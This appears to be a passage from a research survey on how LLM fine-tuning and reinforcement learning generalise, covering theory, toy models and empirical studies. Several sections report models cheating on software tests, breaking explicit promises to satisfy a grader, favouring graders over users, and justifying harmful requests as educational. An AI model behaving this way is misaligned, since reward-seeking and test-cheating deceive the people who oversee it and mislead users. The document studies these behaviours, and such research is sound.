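Training on varied prompts fixed the problem of handling new instructions, while training on written reasoning helped with harder puzzles. The combination beat reinforcement learning on almost every test, though not on five-card games with a Llama model. But the reinforcement learning was sometimes weak. With Llama, it solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles even under training conditions. The written reasoning also came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. So the experiment shows that supervised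 training on good data can generalise, but not that we can produce such data without reinforcement learning.

How well a fine-tuned model generalises also depends on how long it is trained. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, a model with 14 billion parameters had improved a lot at mathematics but little elsewhere, and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on a graduate-level science test, and its score for following instructions had passed the original level. Researchers who stop training early can therefore mistake a temporary dip for a failure to generalise.

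In the same study, training on solutions to a simple arithmetic game also improved the larger model's performance in science and programming. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned general procedures, such as checking a result and backtracking. Smaller models gained little or got worse, though they tended to produce similarly long solutions. The procedures also transferred to harmful requests. Fine-tuned models were more willing to answer these, often after generating reasoning that justified the request as educational. This effect was much smaller when the training data contained no reasoning.

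Other work changes the fine-tuning method. The gradient of supervised fine-tuning equals a policy gradient in which the recorded answer earns a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability the model currently gives it, and all other answers earn nothing. An answer with probability 0.001 has an implied reward of 1,000, so training pushes the model strongly towards text it would rarely write. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's loss by its probability to correct this, and report better generalisation in mathematics and programming. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead filters the training data of models that handle both images and text.

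Reinforcement learning has one automatic advantage, because the model trains on answers it might actually give. Supervised fine-tuning can get much of the same benefit from suitable data, so the original slogan, that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises, is too simple.

### When rewarding only the answer teaches the steps

Reinforcement learning often scores only the final answer, so different ways of reasoning can earn the same reward. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved which kind of reasoning policy gradient training produces in a simple case. The input describes two separate chains, each with n points linked by arrows, and gives a starting point on one of them. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that chain contains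 the starting point.

The natural solution is to follow the arrows. A model could also move back and forth along the right chain for a very long time before reaching the end and still earn almost full reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can implement either solution. They also prove, under standard complexity-theory assumptions, that no fixed-depth transformer can solve every version of the task in a single step.

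Their main theorem concerns training data in which a share c of the examples start within a fixed distance of the end and all the others start far from it. After a training time on the order of n²/(cε²), the model follows the arrow at each step with probability at least 1 − ε from any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. If every training example starts at least some fixed fraction of n from the end, the model barely changes even after a training time exponential in n.

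A simplified version shows why easy examples matter. Suppose that at each step the model either follows the arrow or, with probability 0.2, jumps to a place from which it is equally likely to reach either end. From two steps away, it avoids jumping 64% of the time, so its average reward is 0.82. From 100 steps away, it almost always jumps at some point, so its average reward is 0.5. The slope of the reward with respect to the jump probability is about −0.8 from two steps away and about −0.00000001 from 100. Policy gradient can therefore use the short examples to learn not to jump, and the same rule then works on the long ones.

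This also suggests why training favours the direct route. Every detour adds steps, and each step is another chance to jump to another chain. Once the model never jumps, training no longer discourages detours, much as the linear controller's response at e₂ stopped improving once it handled e₁. The theorem therefore assumes that the model starts with some tendency to jump. It also assumes a slight initial preference for going forwards, exact gradients, linear attention and a symmetric start, and it lets training change only the attention weights.

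Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a general-purpose language model with three billion parameters on systems of arithmetic equations, again rewarding only the answer. On problems of difficulty 15, the model scored 52.9% after training on those problems alone and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15. It scored 91.6% after training on a mixture from 1 to 10, which contained nothing as hard as the test. When the equations formed a single chain, 98 of 100 correct solutions used the efficient method of tracing the chain back and then calculating forwards.

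Language models trained only on very easy problems did not generalise to hard ones, which fits the theorem less well because it allows all the training examples to be easy. The theorem explains why easy examples are useful, but developers cannot use it to work out what mixture of easy and hard examples a real model needs.

### Habits that spread beyond their context

The mix of training tasks can also create unwanted habits. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to learn about an environment over a series of tasks. In one game, the buttons A to D move the player in directions that change between environments, so an agent must use what it has noted from earlier attempts. After training, its success rate on the fourth task in an environment rose from 28% to 76%. Chen and colleagues warn that an unsuitable mix of tasks can instead build a fixed bias into the model,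 and support this with a toy model.

An example with two actions and two contexts shows how such a bias arises. Suppose action A is right in the first context, B is right in the second, and 90% of training takes place in the first. The policy's score for A is b + w in the first context and b − w in the second, where b is a preference for A common to both contexts. A policy with b = 0 and a large w would be almost perfect. But if policy gradient starts with b and w at zero and takes very small steps, b grows nearly as fast as w at first, because A is usually right.

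When this policy is right 95% of the time in the common context, it is right only 66% of the time in the rare one. In an unfamiliar context that gives no cue, it picks A about 76% of the time. Further training makes it almost perfect in both familiar contexts, but b settles at about 1.1, so the policy still picks A 75% of the time without a cue. Training on equal numbers of the two contexts would leave b at zero.

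A shared component could also explain why narrow training on bad behaviour sometimes has broad effects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which training on overt reward hacking, such as cheating on software tests, made models misbehave on unrelated prompts. The training does not require this, since a model could cheat on tests and behave well everywhere else.

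One hypothesis is that changing a model's behaviour in general takes a smaller change in its weights than changing it on one kind of task. Suppose fine-tuning has to change a model's output by 1 on programming tasks. One weight affects only programming, with strength 1. Another affects every task, with strength 3, because pretraining has built a strong feature for dishonest conduct in general. The first weight alone would have to change by 1, and the second alone by only a third. Gradient descent from the pretrained weights makes the smallest sufficient change, which is 0.1 in the first weight and 0.3 in the second. The second weight therefore produces 90% of the effect, and that part carries over to other tasks.

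Another hypothesis is that the general change is more stable, meaning that small disturbances to the weights do less to undo it. The linear example does not support this, because the same noise in the weights disturbs the output on programming tasks equally, whichever solution the model has learned. A large network could behave differently. The example also shows only how a general change in behaviour could require a smaller change to the weights. Whether pretrained models have a general feature strong enough for this has to be tested empirically.

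If a shared feature makes the general change easier to learn, training on good behaviour should spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI set out to test this with reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. To limit the spread of bad behaviour, developers can use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that permits the behaviour, but Højmark and colleagues note that this helps only partly.

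### Learning to please the grader

In CoinRun, agents learned to run right because that had always earned the same reward as getting the coin. For a language model, the reward itself is another possible proxy goal. Training data and prompts contain a lot of information about how graders work, so a model can learn to infer what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

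Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a software test but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. This model behaves as intended, though for the wrong reason, so it is seeking reward but not hacking it. A game-playing agent that drives a boat in circles to collect points hacks its reward with no concept of a grader.

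The usual remedy for a proxy goal is to train on cases where pursuing it doesn't achieve the intended goal, such as levels with the coin somewhere else. This may not work against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns a high reward in every case, including the new ones, so training never penalises the strategy.

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that the copies could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The models came from two stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

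| Stage of the run | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model from late in training depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared on average across 14 programming tests, where the documents described trivial preferences such as double quotation marks. Models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the size of the increase varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties' preferences, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so the models were not simply becoming more responsive to documents in general. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference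 from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is strong evidence of reward-seeking in one company's training run, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning always produces it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this result which differences matter.

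### Why some traits spread during training

Theorists have begun to ask what makes a trait such as reward-seeking more common as training proceeds. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. If each answer's trait is fixed, the change in how common the trait is equals

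Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two.

A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward itself. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and a certain phrase appears in 70% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones. The phrase then appears in 55% of all answers. If an update raises the share of correct answers to 60% without changing how often the phrase appears in correct or wrong answers, the phrase appears in 60% of all answers. The equation describes the effect of an update exactly but can't predict it, because we have to know the update before we can calculate the covariance.

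Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one possible pressure, based on the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out rare, as long as training is varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it wins and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

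A short calculation shows where such a boundary could come from. Suppose there are N equally common environments. In each one, the model can succeed through a local habit, which works only there, or through a general strategy, which works everywhere. Let the starting probabilities be p for the local habit and q for the general strategy. Under policy gradient with softmax scores, each success raises the score of whatever produced it. Each local habit gains only from its own environment, while the general strategy gains from all N. The general strategy therefore pulls ahead if

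N q > p.

If p is 10% and q is 0.1%, this takes more than 100 environments. If q is ten times smaller, it takes ten times as many. The total number of updates does not affect this threshold, so spreading the same computation over more environments can change which strategy training selects.

The calculation assumes that the general strategy always succeeds and that the model fully shares it between environments. These assumptions may not hold in a real network. The calculation also applies to any general strategy, including honestly trying to do what the user wants. If graders always reward what the developers intended, varied training favours this strategy and reward-seeking equally, and whichever starts out more likely stays ahead. If graders sometimes reward the wrong thing, reward-seeking has the advantage in those cases. On this account, the model's inclinations at the start of reinforcement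 learning and its graders' error rate could matter as much as the variety of its training.
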